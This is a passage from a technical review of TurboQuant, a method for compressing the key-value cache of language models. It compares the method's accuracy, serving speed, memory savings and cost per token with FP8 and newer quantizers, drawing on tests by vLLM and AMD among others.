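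How the system scales numbers before rounding seems to matter more than the codebook. When the team replaced the single length for each vector with a separate scale for each block of 32 numbers, GPT-OSS-20B's GPQA score rose from 62.4% to 65.6%. Then replacing the fitted codebook with evenly spaced levels gave 65.3%, a difference within the margin of error. However, a production version with one length per vector scored 65.0%, so even this comparison doesn't clearly show which design is more accurate.

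The team used these results to design UltraQuant, which rotates the keys but rounds to a 4-bit number format that AMD's newest chips can read directly. An 8-bit scale for each block of 32 numbers brings the total to 4.25 bits per number.

*UltraQuant* also includes a test on SWE-bench Lite, in which a model works as a programming agent and tries to fix real software bugs over many steps. Both 4-bit methods left the first and last two layers uncompressed. The table shows how many of 100 tasks each model solved.

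| Cache | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 62 | 28 |
| FP8 | 62 | 21 |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits, refitted codebook | 61 | 27 |
| UltraQuant | 59 | 24 |

Each model completed one fewer task with TurboQuant, which is encouraging because agents read and write far more text than the models in Google's tests did. But with only 100 tasks, chance can easily change the count by several. Chance probably also explains why FP8 did worse than both 4-bit methods on Qwen3-235B.

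### Newer methods for compressing the cache

By late 2026, TurboQuant had become a common baseline for new cache quantizers. Shao and colleagues made the broadest comparison at 4 bits. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far compression shifts a model's probabilities for the next token, with zero meaning no change. The table gives the geometric mean of this divergence over 12 models, multiplied by 1,000.

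| Method | Bits per number | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 4-bit rounding in blocks of 32 | 4.5 | 16.7 |
| TurboQuant in vLLM, 4 bits | 4.9–7.1 | 14.4 |
| Hadamard transform, then 4-bit rounding in blocks | 4.5 | 11.1 |
| FlagRot | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Transform fitted to sample data, then 4-bit rounding | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| FlagRot combined with the fitted transform | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| FP8 | 8 | 3.7 |

TurboQuant used more memory than plain rounding and was more accurate on average, but it was less accurate on three of the 12 models. A Hadamard transform followed by ordinary rounding in blocks did better than both. Because this method and TurboQuant both rotate the vectors, the result supports AMD's finding that separate scales for small blocks can improve accuracy more than an optimal codebook does.

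The exempt layers can strongly affect results, as in Qwen2.5-7B, where constant offsets in the first and last layers make a few key channels extremely large. Plain 4-bit rounding gave a divergence of 4,698 on the same scale, and TurboQuant gave 17.9. vLLM leaves exactly these layers uncompressed, so the difference is weak evidence about TurboQuant's rounding. Shao and colleagues left the model out of the average. They could largely fix plain rounding on this model by subtracting the average key first, which leaves the attention weights unchanged.

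FlagRot is based on the observation that rotation sometimes makes keys harder to round. For example, a four-coordinate Hadamard transform turns the flat vector (1, 1, 1, 1) into the spiky vector (2, 0, 0, 0). In keys from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, rotation increased the error for about two thirds of the flattest pieces of 32 numbers, but for only about one in six of the spikiest.

FlagRot therefore tries each piece both with and without rotation. It uses queries from sample text to estimate which version will disturb attention less, keeps that version, and records the choice in an unused sign bit. TurboQuant needs rotation more than block-wise methods do, because its fixed codebook is designed for coordinates that follow a known distribution. Even so, adding FlagRot's choice before TurboQuant's own rotation reduced the divergence at 3 bits from 11.4 to 10.1.

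That 3-bit test kept the first 4 and the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. Under the same conditions, KIVI had a divergence of only 3.7 with 3-bit codes. KIVI also stores scales and zero points, which bring it to 3.5 bits per number, compared with about 3.1 for TurboQuant, but the gap in divergence is large for such a small difference in size. In Google's LongBench tests, TurboQuant matched or beat KIVI with less memory. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, since Google gave outlier channels more bits and measured task scores, but the 3-bit test casts doubt on TurboQuant's lead over KIVI, the older method.

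The divergence is a sensitive measure, but it doesn't show how many answers become wrong. The texts in these tests were also only 2,048 tokens long. On the 16 English tasks of LongBench, plain 4-bit rounding changed the scores of three models by +0.2, −0.6 and 0.0 points when the first 4 and latest 128 tokens stayed uncompressed. FlagRot changed them by 0.0, −0.1 and −0.2. At 4 bits, LongBench scores hardly differ between a good cache quantizer and a simple one.

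*Read What Matters*, published in October 2026, reports a similar contrast. TurboQuant with 4-bit keys and values, again with four layers exempt, slightly worsened predictions of ordinary web text on all six models tested. But on three sets of LongBench questions, the changes in two models' scores ranged from a loss of 0.42 points to a gain of 0.79. Each set had only 100 questions, and the models processed the prompts with an uncompressed cache.

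ReadKV, the new method in that paper, can read fewer bits than it stores. It stores each number in 8 bits, the first few of which give a rough value. For each query, it reads more bits of the key channels that most affect the scores, then more bits of the values with the most attention weight. With the same layers exempt, reading an average of 4 bits raised perplexity by 0.09% to 0.22%, compared with 0.45% to 1.74% for TurboQuant.

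ReadKV needs more memory for this accuracy. With the exempt layers included, its cache takes 54% to 57% of the uncompressed size on these models, while TurboQuant's takes 32% to 37%. ReadKV therefore suits systems short of memory bandwidth, while TurboQuant is better for fitting more conversations into the same memory.

In FlagRot's tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.8-27B scored 2.8 percentage points lower with 4-bit FlagRot than with an uncompressed cache, and 4.8 points lower with FP8. But a second run with the uncompressed cache also scored 3.0 points lower than the first. A single comparison on an agent benchmark therefore can't reliably detect the loss of 1 to 4 points that vLLM measured for 4-bit TurboQuant.

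### Failures to replicate the paper

Tim Dettmers (2026), a researcher known for his work on quantizing language models, wrote on X in late May 2026 that TurboQuant is "not a competitive method nor a good benchmark". He said that researchers, including himself, could not replicate the paper, and that its performance would not be great even if they could. He asked people to stop using it.

Dettmers's post doesn't show which result failed or by how much, because he didn't report his models, settings or scores. He is an expert who had tried TurboQuant, so the post deserves some weight, but less than a documented test.

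The paper leaves several settings unspecified, which makes an exact replication hard. A failure to reproduce the scores could mean that they are wrong or that the paper's description is incomplete.

Near-lossless results on LongBench at about 4 bits are easy to believe, because outside researchers obtained them with both TurboQuant and simpler methods. *UltraQuant* reports similar results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the TurboQuant paper's main model. At 4.25 bits, its method scored 100% on a needle test, compared with 99.5% without compression, and lost 0.22 points on LongBench-E.

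## Measurements of speed when serving users

With 4 bits for keys and values, TurboQuant reduces most models' accuracy only slightly. Its effect on speed varies more and depends largely on how much spare memory the server has. Zandieh and Mirrokni's eightfold speedup covers only the computation of attention scores, so it is weak evidence of how much faster a server will run. Users notice how long they wait for the first token and how quickly the rest follow. Operators also care about throughput, the number of tokens the server handles per second across all users.

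### How much time a smaller cache could save

A smaller cache can speed up decoding because reading the weights and the cache takes far longer than the arithmetic. In *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang (2026) calculates that attention in Llama-3.1-8B needs about 4 operations per byte of BF16 cache, while Nvidia's H200 chip can do about 206 in the time it takes to read one byte.

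The H200 reads 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so it needs 3.3 milliseconds to read the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and another 3.6 to read a full 16 GiB cache. A 4-bit TurboQuant cache would take 0.9 milliseconds, which would shorten the whole step from 6.9 to 4.3 milliseconds and let the model write up to 1.6 times as fast. With four such users at once, the limit rises to 2.5 times, because the chip reads the weights once for everyone but must read each user's cache separately. With short texts, the weights account for nearly all the reading, so a smaller cache saves almost no time.

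FP8 comes close to its theoretical saving. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, timed Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 chip with a single user. Each new token took 6.44 milliseconds plus 0.044 per 1,000 tokens of context with a BF16 cache, and 6.58 plus 0.024 with FP8. FP8 is faster beyond about 7,000 tokens of context, and at 125,000 it takes 9.5 milliseconds instead of 11.9. With eight simultaneous requests of about 20,000 tokens each, FP8 raised throughput by 14.9%.

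These gains are possible because the H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers directly. vLLM converts the query to FP8 too, and does both multiplications in attention (with the keys and with the values) in FP8.

### The cost of unpacking

No chip can multiply TurboQuant's stored positions directly. For every number in the cache, the program has to extract the bits from a byte, look up the centroid and convert it to a format the chip can multiply, usually BF16. It repeats this for each new token, because keeping the unpacked numbers would take up the memory that compression saved.

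Zhang calculates how much unpacking Nvidia's H200 chip can do while reading memory at full speed. The chip can issue about 33 trillion instructions per second, or 7 for each byte it reads at that speed. In a typical 4-bit format, that allows 3.9 instructions per number for both unpacking and the attention arithmetic. A program that needs more reads memory more slowly. vLLM's code for the UltraQuant format, which the H200 can't read directly, used 22.5 instructions per number and only 8% of the available memory bandwidth.

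Speed depends heavily on how the program unpacks the cache. An early TurboQuant version for vLLM unpacked the cache into temporary BF16 storage before computing attention. On an H100 with Qwen2.5-7B, it fit 2.7 times as many tokens but reached only 36% of BF16's throughput. Newer versions unpack each piece within the attention computation and never store the unpacked data.

Other programs were slow too. In *Read What Matters*, attention in one layer with 8,000 tokens of context took 0.154 milliseconds with 4-bit TurboQuant and 0.051 with BF16 on an Nvidia A10G. Agrawal and Mayer (2026) tested a volunteer's implementation on an A100 in *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving*. At 4 bits, it lengthened Llama's time to first token by 10% on texts above 8,000 tokens and severely reduced throughput. They ran their summarization test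 only once because each run took three to four days.

The rotation doesn't seem to be the main cause. *SAW-INT4* (2026) reports that adding a Hadamard transform to ordinary 4-bit rounding left throughput unchanged within measurement error, and that the combination was still faster than BF16.

### Latency and throughput on Nvidia's H100

The vLLM study also measured speed, running Qwen3-30B on two H100 chips and Llama-3.3-70B on four. Latency in the table is the time to complete a batch of 1 to 64 requests, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 256-token answer. The throughput tests used prompts of 256 to 4,096 tokens. All results are relative to a BF16 cache. The ranges cover the different bit-widths and, for latency, the different batch sizes.

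| Cache | Latency, Qwen3-30B | Latency, Llama-3.3-70B | Throughput, Qwen3-30B | Throughput, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | About equal | About equal | About equal | About equal |
| TurboQuant | 10–60% higher | 10–68% higher | 73–80% | 66–75% |

TurboQuant was slower than BF16 in every setting, and the 3-bit version had the lowest throughput. On Llama, the gap between TurboQuant and BF16 tended to widen as the number of requests in a batch increased, because the chip had more cache to unpack.

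The short prompts put TurboQuant at a disadvantage because they leave little cache to read. Inefficient code also slowed it down. In April 2026, vLLM contributor hoseung2 pointed out in *Optimize k8v4 decode attention with GQA head grouping* that the TurboQuant code processed each query head separately. In the Qwen3 models tested, four or eight query heads share the same keys and values, so the chip loaded the same data four or eight times. Processing the heads together raised throughput by 16.5% to 27.2% on A100 and H100 chips, but the change applied only to the setting with 8-bit keys.

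### Why some requests waited 17 seconds

TurboQuant had a clear advantage over BF16 in one test. Kurtić and colleagues sent Llama-3.3-70B 300 requests as fast as possible, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 512. They recorded the time within which 99% of requests had received their first token:

- about 17 seconds with BF16
- under 3.5 seconds with every TurboQuant setting
- about 1.3 seconds with FP8

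They attribute the long wait to a shortage of memory. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, so one token takes up 320 KiB of cache in BF16. All 300 requests need 151 GB of cache and the weights need 141 GB, a total of 292 GB of the 320 GB on four chips. vLLM normally leaves about a tenth of the memory free, so the requests don't quite fit, and some have to wait until others finish and release their space. FP8 halves the cache to about 76 GB, so all the requests fit.

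Queueing may be only part of the explanation. Processing 300 such prompts takes about 43,000 trillion operations, which would take four H100 chips at least 11 seconds at their peak BF16 speed. A wait of 1.3 seconds seems possible only if vLLM skipped most of that work, perhaps because it still held the caches of the same prompts from earlier runs. Memory would be the cause even then, because a smaller cache is more likely to remain in memory from one run to the next.

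In the same burst, once an answer had begun, TurboQuant took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long per token as BF16, while FP8 was almost twice as fast as BF16. On Qwen3-30B, memory was plentiful, so BF16 had no long queue, and TurboQuant took up to twice as long as BF16 to produce the first token.

### How AMD made the code faster

AMD's tests show how much of the slowdown came from the software. Chakrabarti and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.5 on two of AMD's MI355X chips, with 64 simultaneous requests, prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. vLLM's open-source TurboQuant code reached 32% of BF16's throughput. AMD's three rewrites of that code reached 65%, 89% and finally 95%.

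The table shows how the main changes sped up the attention computation with 32,000 tokens of context. Each row includes the changes above it.

| Change | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Process query heads that share keys and values together, with one program for prefill and decode | 2.6× | 3.3× |
| Store the data so that the chip can read it in long runs, and look up centroids in pairs | 2.9× | 3.6× |
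| Control the chip's matrix units directly, and unpack values once for all heads that share them | 3.2× | 4.1× |
| Keep queries in 16 bits and use the matrix units for the weighted sum of values | 5.5× | 8.5× |
| Use larger matrix operations and keep intermediate results in registers | 10.0× | 12.7× |

One byte holds two 4-bit positions, which makes only 256 possible pairs, so a small table can supply both centroids in one lookup. The matrix units multiply whole blocks of numbers in one operation, and registers are the fastest storage on the chip. The gain for complete requests was smaller, up to about 3.6 times.

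Even the best version had lower throughput than FP8, which reached 108% of BF16's throughput in the same test. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, TurboQuant moved 16% ahead of BF16, but FP8 was 37.5% ahead. According to *UltraQuant*, AMD's optimized TurboQuant took 2.45 times as long as FP8 for the attention computation alone, although it read half as much data. AMD's UltraQuant format, which the MI355X can read without a codebook, took 1.18 times as long.

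A 4-bit cache can be faster than an FP8 cache even on chips that don't support 4-bit numbers. Zhang wrote new code for the H200 that overlaps loading, unpacking and multiplying, and arranges the cache so that the unpacked numbers go straight to the matrix units. The code uses a standard 4-bit number format and rotated keys. With at least eight simultaneous requests, Llama-3.1-8B produced tokens 1.12 to 1.64 times as fast as with FP8. Leaving out the main unpacking step would have saved only about 13% of the attention time.

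Balın reports that SealKV's 4-bit version reached a peak generation speed 2.81 times that of BF16 in vLLM, with 64,000 tokens of context. Neither this result nor Zhang's is for TurboQuant. Zhang's number format is easier to unpack than TurboQuant's because a program can rebuild each number by moving its bits into place, while TurboQuant's irregularly spaced centroids require a lookup.

### A test with long conversations

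When a user sends another message in a long conversation, the server needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. If they are still in memory, it processes only the new message. Otherwise it must repeat the prefill for the entire conversation. The cache hit rate is the share of prompt tokens whose keys and values the server can reuse.

Chakrabarti and colleagues designed a test around this with 100 conversations, 32 of them active at a time. Each conversation began with 2,000 tokens shared by all and about 25,000 of its own, similar to the instructions and documents an AI agent keeps in its context. Six rounds followed, each adding 2,000 to 3,000 tokens of input and a 200-token answer. The model was again MiniMax-M2.5 on two MI355X chips.

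| Measure | FP8 | TurboQuant, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Cache hit rate | 5.3% | 67.7% |
| Median time to first token | 13.9 s | 0.89 s |
| Total throughput, tokens per second | 17,536 | 28,539 |

TurboQuant's cache is about half the size of FP8's, yet the hit rate rose almost thirteenfold. A simplified example shows why. Suppose 32 conversations take turns and the server has room for 20 of their caches. If it always deletes the cache that has gone unused the longest, each conversation's cache will be gone by the time its next message arrives, and the hit rate will be zero. With room for all 32, the server can reuse every cache.

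AMD sells the chips and chose a workload that suits the method, with long contexts, short answers and many returning users. Chakrabarti and colleagues call it a scenario in which TurboQuant is especially effective. Short answers help because they leave little time for delays from slow unpacking to add up.

AMD's later test in *UltraQuant* is less one-sided. It replayed anonymized sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and gradually raised the number of simultaneous sessions from 6 towards 48. The table shows how many requests received their first token within 120 seconds during a ten-minute period.

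| Cache | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 77 | 37 |
| FP8 | 168 | 80 |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits, AMD's code | 140 | 131 |
| UltraQuant | 209 | 162 |

TurboQuant served far more requests than BF16 on both models. But on MiniMax-M2.5, which had the sixteenfold improvement in the first test, it served 17% fewer requests than FP8 did.

### When TurboQuant is faster than FP8

FP8 was faster than TurboQuant in the vLLM study but slower in AMD's conversation test because the two tests had different working sets, the caches a server needs to keep ready at one time. In the vLLM study, the working set fit in memory with FP8, so the extra memory TurboQuant freed brought no benefit, and unpacking still took time. In AMD's test, the working set was about a million tokens, which fit with TurboQuant but not with FP8. TurboQuant therefore avoided repeated prefill, which saved much more time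 than unpacking took.

*UltraQuant* reports speeds on a single system when the FP8 cache fits in memory and when it doesn't. With 64 simultaneous requests to MiniMax-M2.5, FP8 was fastest on short and medium prompts, and TurboQuant's throughput was 7% to 10% lower. At about 40,000 tokens per prompt, the FP8 cache no longer fitted, so the server began to delete and recompute caches, and the wait for the first token rose to about seven times the wait with short prompts. With UltraQuant, which is about as compact as TurboQuant, the wait hardly changed.

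A small difference in available memory can change the result. In another of AMD's tests with long conversations, the server could use 60% of the chips' memory, and FP8 slowed down in the later rounds. With 65%, FP8 did not slow down, and it performed about as well as TurboQuant and UltraQuant. The size of TurboQuant's advantage in any one test is therefore a poor guide to its advantage on a server with more memory or fewer users.

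Zhang found a similar threshold on Nvidia's H200, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens and answers of about 8,000. The targets were a first token within 2 seconds and at most 100 milliseconds for each later one. Up to 1.25 requests per second, every request met both targets with either FP8 or the new 4-bit code. At 1.4 requests per second, the FP8 cache was full and only 82% of requests met them, while every request still did with the 4-bit code. On the larger Qwen2.5-72B, whose weights leave less room for the cache, one chip could sustain 1.67 to 2.20 times as many requests with the 4-bit code as with FP8.

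### Moving the cache to ordinary memory

A server can also copy caches it isn't using to the main processor's memory, which is slower but much larger. Copying them back is usually much faster than repeating the prefill. This helps even without quantization. Singh (2026), in *Benchmarking tiered KV cache offloading on H100 GPUs in OpenShift AI 3.5*, reports that this copying raised throughput 5.8-fold on long-context work and cut the time to first token from 60 seconds to 10.

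In August 2026, AMD combined the two approaches by extending LMCache, an open-source program that moves caches between kinds of memory, to handle TurboQuant's mixture of 4-bit and BF16 layers (Rana, Bao and colleagues, 2026, *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache*). The team replayed Claude Code sessions on MiniMax-M2.5 for 20 minutes, with 32 simultaneous users and contexts of about 100,000 tokens. The BF16 and TurboQuant tests used the same amount of fast memory and 128 GB of ordinary memory.

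| Measure | BF16 | TurboQuant, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completed | 189 | 385 |
| Time within which 95% of requests got a first token | 140 s | 53 s |
| Tokens held in fast memory | 201,280 | 648,064 |
| Cache hit rate over both memories | 75.2% | 86.8% |
| Data copied between memories | 3.30 TB | 1.94 TB |

BF16 had to recompute 24.8% of the reusable context and TurboQuant only 13.2%, although their hit rates look similar. Copying took up about 4% of the run with TurboQuant and 6% with BF16, and it overlapped with other work. When the team doubled the ordinary memory to 256 GB, BF16 completed about as many requests as TurboQuant did with 68 GB, but still had longer waiting times.

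In the published set-up, the team deliberately limited the server to 47.5% of its fast memory, and the model's weights filled most of that share. A normal server would have much more room for the cache, but 32 contexts of 100,000 tokens would still be a heavy load.

Rana and colleagues also compared TurboQuant with FP8 while reducing the ordinary memory from 68 GB to 17 GB. At 68 GB, both caches fitted and FP8 was ahead. At 34 and 17 GB, the FP8 cache didn't fit and TurboQuant completed more requests. Each format had 128 GB in the main test, so FP8 would probably have been a stronger competitor there than BF16.

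## What the smaller cache means for cost and context length

How much a smaller cache saves depends on how much of a server's memory holds cache, because compressing the cache doesn't shrink the model's weights. A sixfold smaller cache therefore doesn't make a server six times cheaper to run. In Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models in the vLLM study, the weights take up more memory than the cache of one long conversation but much less than the caches of ten such conversations.

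### Memory for one conversation and for ten

At 16 bits per number, the weights of Llama-3.3-70B take up 141 GB, and each token adds 320 KiB to the cache. A conversation of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model supports, therefore has a cache of about 43 GB. The totals below include the weights.

| Cache | Cache per conversation | Total, one conversation | Total, ten conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
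| BF16 | 43 GB | 184 GB | 571 GB |
| FP8 | 21.5 GB | 163 GB | 356 GB |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits in vLLM (3.4 times smaller) | 12.6 GB | 154 GB | 267 GB |
| Six times smaller, as Google claimed | 7.2 GB | 148 GB | 213 GB |

With one conversation, the weights take up about three quarters of the total memory, so even the sixfold reduction in the cache lowers the total by only 20%. With ten conversations, the cache takes up three quarters, and the same reduction lowers the total by 63%. The 3.4-fold reduction lowers it by 16% with one conversation and 53% with ten.

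The 3.4-fold capacity gain that Kurtić and colleagues report for 4-bit TurboQuant follows from how vLLM stores the cache. According to vLLM's documentation, a 128-number key takes 64 bytes for its codes and 2 for its length, and a value takes 64 bytes for its codes and 4 for a scale and a zero point. Together they take 134 bytes instead of 512, a 3.8-fold reduction. The first two and last two layers stay in BF16, which lowers the overall reduction across the model's 80 layers to 3.35-fold.

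Compressing those four layers too would save more memory, but the documentation warns against it at low bit-widths. With them compressed, Qwen3-4B scored about 30 points lower on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The 3-bit setting takes 102 bytes for each key-value pair, so with those layers left uncompressed it makes this model's cache 4.2 times smaller, and none of vLLM's settings makes it six times smaller.

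TurboQuant saves less for the many operators who already use an FP8 cache. Switching from FP8 to 4-bit TurboQuant reduces total memory use by 5% with one full conversation and 25% with ten. The saving can't exceed 41% for any number of users, because the FP8 cache is only 1.7 times as large as TurboQuant's.

### Users per server

Suppose a server has four H100 chips with 80 GB each and keeps a tenth of that memory free, as vLLM normally does. After loading the weights, it has about 147 GB left for the cache.

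| Cache | Tokens that fit | Conversations of 131,072 tokens | Conversations of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 449,000 | 3 | 54 |
| FP8 | 897,000 | 6 | 109 |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits | 1.5 million | 11 | 186 |
| Six times smaller | 2.7 million | 20 | 328 |

The extra room is useful only if users fill it. If 40 people hold conversations of 8,192 tokens, their caches fit even in BF16, so all 40 can be served without compression. If the same 40 people each attach a long document and reach 32,768 tokens, they need cache for 1.3 million tokens in total. All 40 caches fit with TurboQuant, but only 27 fit with FP8.

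A prefix is the text at the start of a prompt, such as instructions or a document. When several users have the same prefix, the server can store its cache just once. If ten full conversations share their first 100,000 tokens, their total cache in BF16 drops from 571 GB to 276 GB, and all ten fit on four chips without compression. This sharing leaves less memory for TurboQuant to save.

TurboQuant is more valuable when a system reuses a conversation's cache from one message to the next. The earlier text is the prefix of the next message, so its cache takes up space even while the user is reading or typing. AMD's test with returning conversations showed a large gain for this reason.

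### Cost per token

An operator's hardware cost per token is the hourly cost of the server divided by the tokens it produces in an hour. High-performance memory now accounts for more than 75% of an AI server's hardware cost, according to TrendForce's *Google Says Memory Tops 75% of Server BOM* (2026). But operators can't order an H100 with less memory, so compression saves them money only if it lets them use fewer chips or serve more users with the same ones.

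An operator could use fewer chips to serve the ten full conversations. Operators usually split a model like this over two, four or eight chips, each with about 72 GB of usable memory.

- In BF16, the total of 571 GB just fits on eight chips, which have 576 GB.
- In FP8, the 356 GB don't fit on four chips, which have 288 GB, so the operator again needs eight.
- With 4-bit TurboQuant, the 267 GB fit on four.

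TurboQuant thus halves the number of chips needed, from eight to four. In theory, the four could work as fast as the eight, because each would read about 67 GB from memory for every new token, compared with 71 GB in BF16. The cost per token would then fall by half. But unpacking the compressed cache takes time. If that reduced the speed by a quarter, the saving would shrink to a third, and if it reduced the speed by half, there would be no saving.

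TurboQuant's cost advantage over FP8 is smaller. In an FP8 server with eight chips, each chip would read only 44 GB per token, so the server would generate tokens about 1.5 times as fast as the TurboQuant one. But it would use twice as many chips, so each token would cost up to a third more than with TurboQuant. Any delay from unpacking TurboQuant's cache would narrow that gap.

For other numbers of users, TurboQuant may save no chips, or no more than FP8 does. One full conversation needs 184 GB in BF16 and 154 GB with TurboQuant. Both exceed the 144 GB available on two chips, so the operator needs four either way. Five conversations need eight chips in BF16, but four are enough with either FP8 or TurboQuant.

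VentureBeat claimed a 50% cut in costs in the headline of *Google's new TurboQuant algorithm speeds up AI memory 8x*. That is possible for ten long conversations that previously used BF16, but it doesn't hold in general.

A smaller cache lets an operator serve more users at once on the same chips. A full server reads roughly the same amount of memory for each step of generation, whatever the cache format, and each step produces one token per conversation. Four H100s can hold 3 full-length conversations with BF16, 6 with FP8 and 11 with TurboQuant, so they produce that many tokens per step. These figures give an upper limit on the gain because they leave out the time needed to unpack the compressed cache.

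Compression lowered the cost per token in some tests and raised it in others. Chakrabarti and colleagues measured 1.63 times the throughput of FP8 in their test with returning conversations, which corresponds to a 39% lower cost per token processed. In the vLLM study's tests with short prompts, Llama-3.3-70B with 4-bit TurboQuant reached 75% of its BF16 throughput, so each token cost a third more.

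AI prices have been falling much faster than compression alone could explain. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, costs fall as much in less than six months as they would from TurboQuant's best case, a one-time 3.4-fold reduction.

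The two figures measure different things, however. Epoch AI's estimate includes switching to newer, smaller models that perform as well as the old ones, whereas TurboQuant can make the same model cheaper to run. Better serving software also contributes to the trend, so the trend includes part of the saving from TurboQuant.

### Longer contexts

On the server with four H100s, memory doesn't limit a single user's context. The server has room for 449,000 tokens in BF16, more than three times what Llama-3.3-70B supports. With TurboQuant it has room for 1.5 million, but the model still can't make good use of a context that long.

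The limit comes from training. Llama models mark positions by rotating queries and keys, which is unrelated to TurboQuant's random rotation. They divide each vector into pairs of coordinates and turn every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, some faster than others. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them. Training includes only distances up to the trained length, and the slowest pairs don't complete a full turn within it. In a longer text, these pairs reach angles that the model wasn't trained on.

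A longer text also spreads attention over more tokens. A token that scores 12 higher than the rest gets 62% of the attention weight among 100,000 others, but only 14% among a million. As texts get longer, a model has to learn to score relevant tokens further above the rest.

Developers can extend the trained length by changing the speeds of rotation and training the model further on long texts. Meta raised the trained length of the largest Llama 3 model from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Compressing the cache does not remove the need for this training.

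A model can perform poorly even at a context length it supports. In the vLLM study's retrieval test, Llama-3.3-70B scored below 10% at 128,000 tokens with an uncompressed cache, and more memory would not have raised that score.

Long prompts also take time to process. Kübler and colleagues model the time to first token with a term that grows with the square of the prompt's length, so that part of the wait quadruples when the length doubles. TurboQuant shrinks the cache this processing produces but doesn't remove the computation.

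Compression does lengthen the usable context when memory runs out before the trained length. Suppose the operator runs Llama-3.3-70B on two H100s and lets it use 95% of their memory. The weights leave about 11 GB, which has to hold the cache:

- about 33,000 tokens in BF16
- about 67,000 in FP8
- about 113,000 with 4-bit TurboQuant
- about 200,000 with a sixfold smaller cache, of which the model can use 131,072

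Temporary buffers would reduce all four numbers somewhat. People who run models on their own computers are often in this position, because the weights fill most of the memory. The same can happen with models trained for very long texts, such as Qwen3.5-27B, which accepts up to a million tokens.

### Models that already have small caches

Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values, already makes the cache of Llama-3.3-70B eight times smaller. Without it, one full conversation would take 344 GB instead of 43 GB. Newer models reduce the cache further, which leaves TurboQuant less to compress.

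DeepSeek V3 uses multi-head latent attention. In each layer, a learned matrix condenses each token's internal state into a vector of 512 numbers, which the model stores with another 64 numbers that carry the token's position. Other learned matrices can recover keys and values for all 128 heads from the stored vector. Storing a separate key and value of 128 numbers for each head would take 32,768 numbers per layer, 57 times as many as the 576 that DeepSeek V3 stores. Because the model trains with the compact vectors from the start, it can adapt to them, whereas quantization adds errors to a model that has already been trained.

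AMD's version of TurboQuant doesn't support latent attention. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore call TurboQuant a poor fit for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with this design, and list quantizing the compact vectors that latent attention stores as future work. A program could round the numbers in these vectors to fewer bits, but all heads share each vector, so an error in one affects the keys and values of every head.

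Sliding windows reduce the cache by limiting some layers to the most recent tokens, which in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b means the latest 128. At 131,072 tokens, such a layer stores about a thousandth as many keys and values as a layer with full attention. Kübler and colleagues found that an FP8 cache raised the throughput of gpt-oss-20b by at most 4.8%, compared with 14.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. They got the best result by leaving the window layers uncompressed, because compressing them took time and saved almost no memory on long texts. The same problem applies to TurboQuant, which also needs more computation than FP8 to unpack the cache.

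A layer that uses linear attention has no growing cache. It keeps a fixed-size block of numbers and updates it with every token, instead of storing a key and a value for each one. Qwen3.5-35B uses linear attention in 30 of its 40 attention layers, so only the other 10 have a growing cache for TurboQuant to compress.

At first, vLLM's TurboQuant would not start with hybrid models like this one. *TurboQuant support for hybrid models*, a code change, fixed this by compressing only the full-attention layers. According to vLLM's documentation, TurboQuant exempts no layers from compression at the beginning and end of hybrids, unlike in the tests by Shao and colleagues.

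The table uses Raschka's figures for cache per token to show how much cache each design still needs for one conversation of 131,072 tokens, stored in 16-bit numbers. The last column assumes that TurboQuant could compress every cached layer 3.8-fold, although current software doesn't allow this for the two DeepSeek models.

| Model | Uncompressed cache | Memory TurboQuant could save |
|---|---|---|
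| Llama-3.3-70B | 43 GB | 31.7 GB |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.2 GB | 6.8 GB |
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 3.2 GB | 2.4 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 0.4 GB | 0.3 GB |

Qwen3-Next has about 160 GB of weights at 16 bits. The cache for ten full conversations brings the total to 192 GB. TurboQuant would lower that to about 168 GB, a saving of 12%, compared with 53% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Qwen3-Next has a small cache per conversation, but the cache for 50 full conversations takes up as much space as the model's weights, and a service for AI agents may need to keep more conversations than that. Hybrid models also tolerated low bit-widths better in AMD's tests. TurboQuant can therefore help them too, but they need far more users or much longer texts than Llama does before it helps.

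### Software that includes TurboQuant

In late March 2026, Kaitchup found requests for TurboQuant and prototypes of it, but no finished support in the main programs for running language models. vLLM's own cache compression went no lower than 8 bits. By May, vLLM included the four TurboQuant settings that Kurtić and colleagues tested, and users could turn one on with a single option.

vLLM remains the clearest case of adoption, though its developers don't present the settings as free. The documentation lists how much each one raises perplexity: 1.17% with 8-bit keys and 4-bit values, 2.71% with 4 bits for both, 10.63% with 3-bit keys and 4-bit values, and 20.59% with 3 bits for both. AMD built its faster code on this version, and Rana and colleagues kept its 4-bit format and its four uncompressed layers when they extended LMCache.

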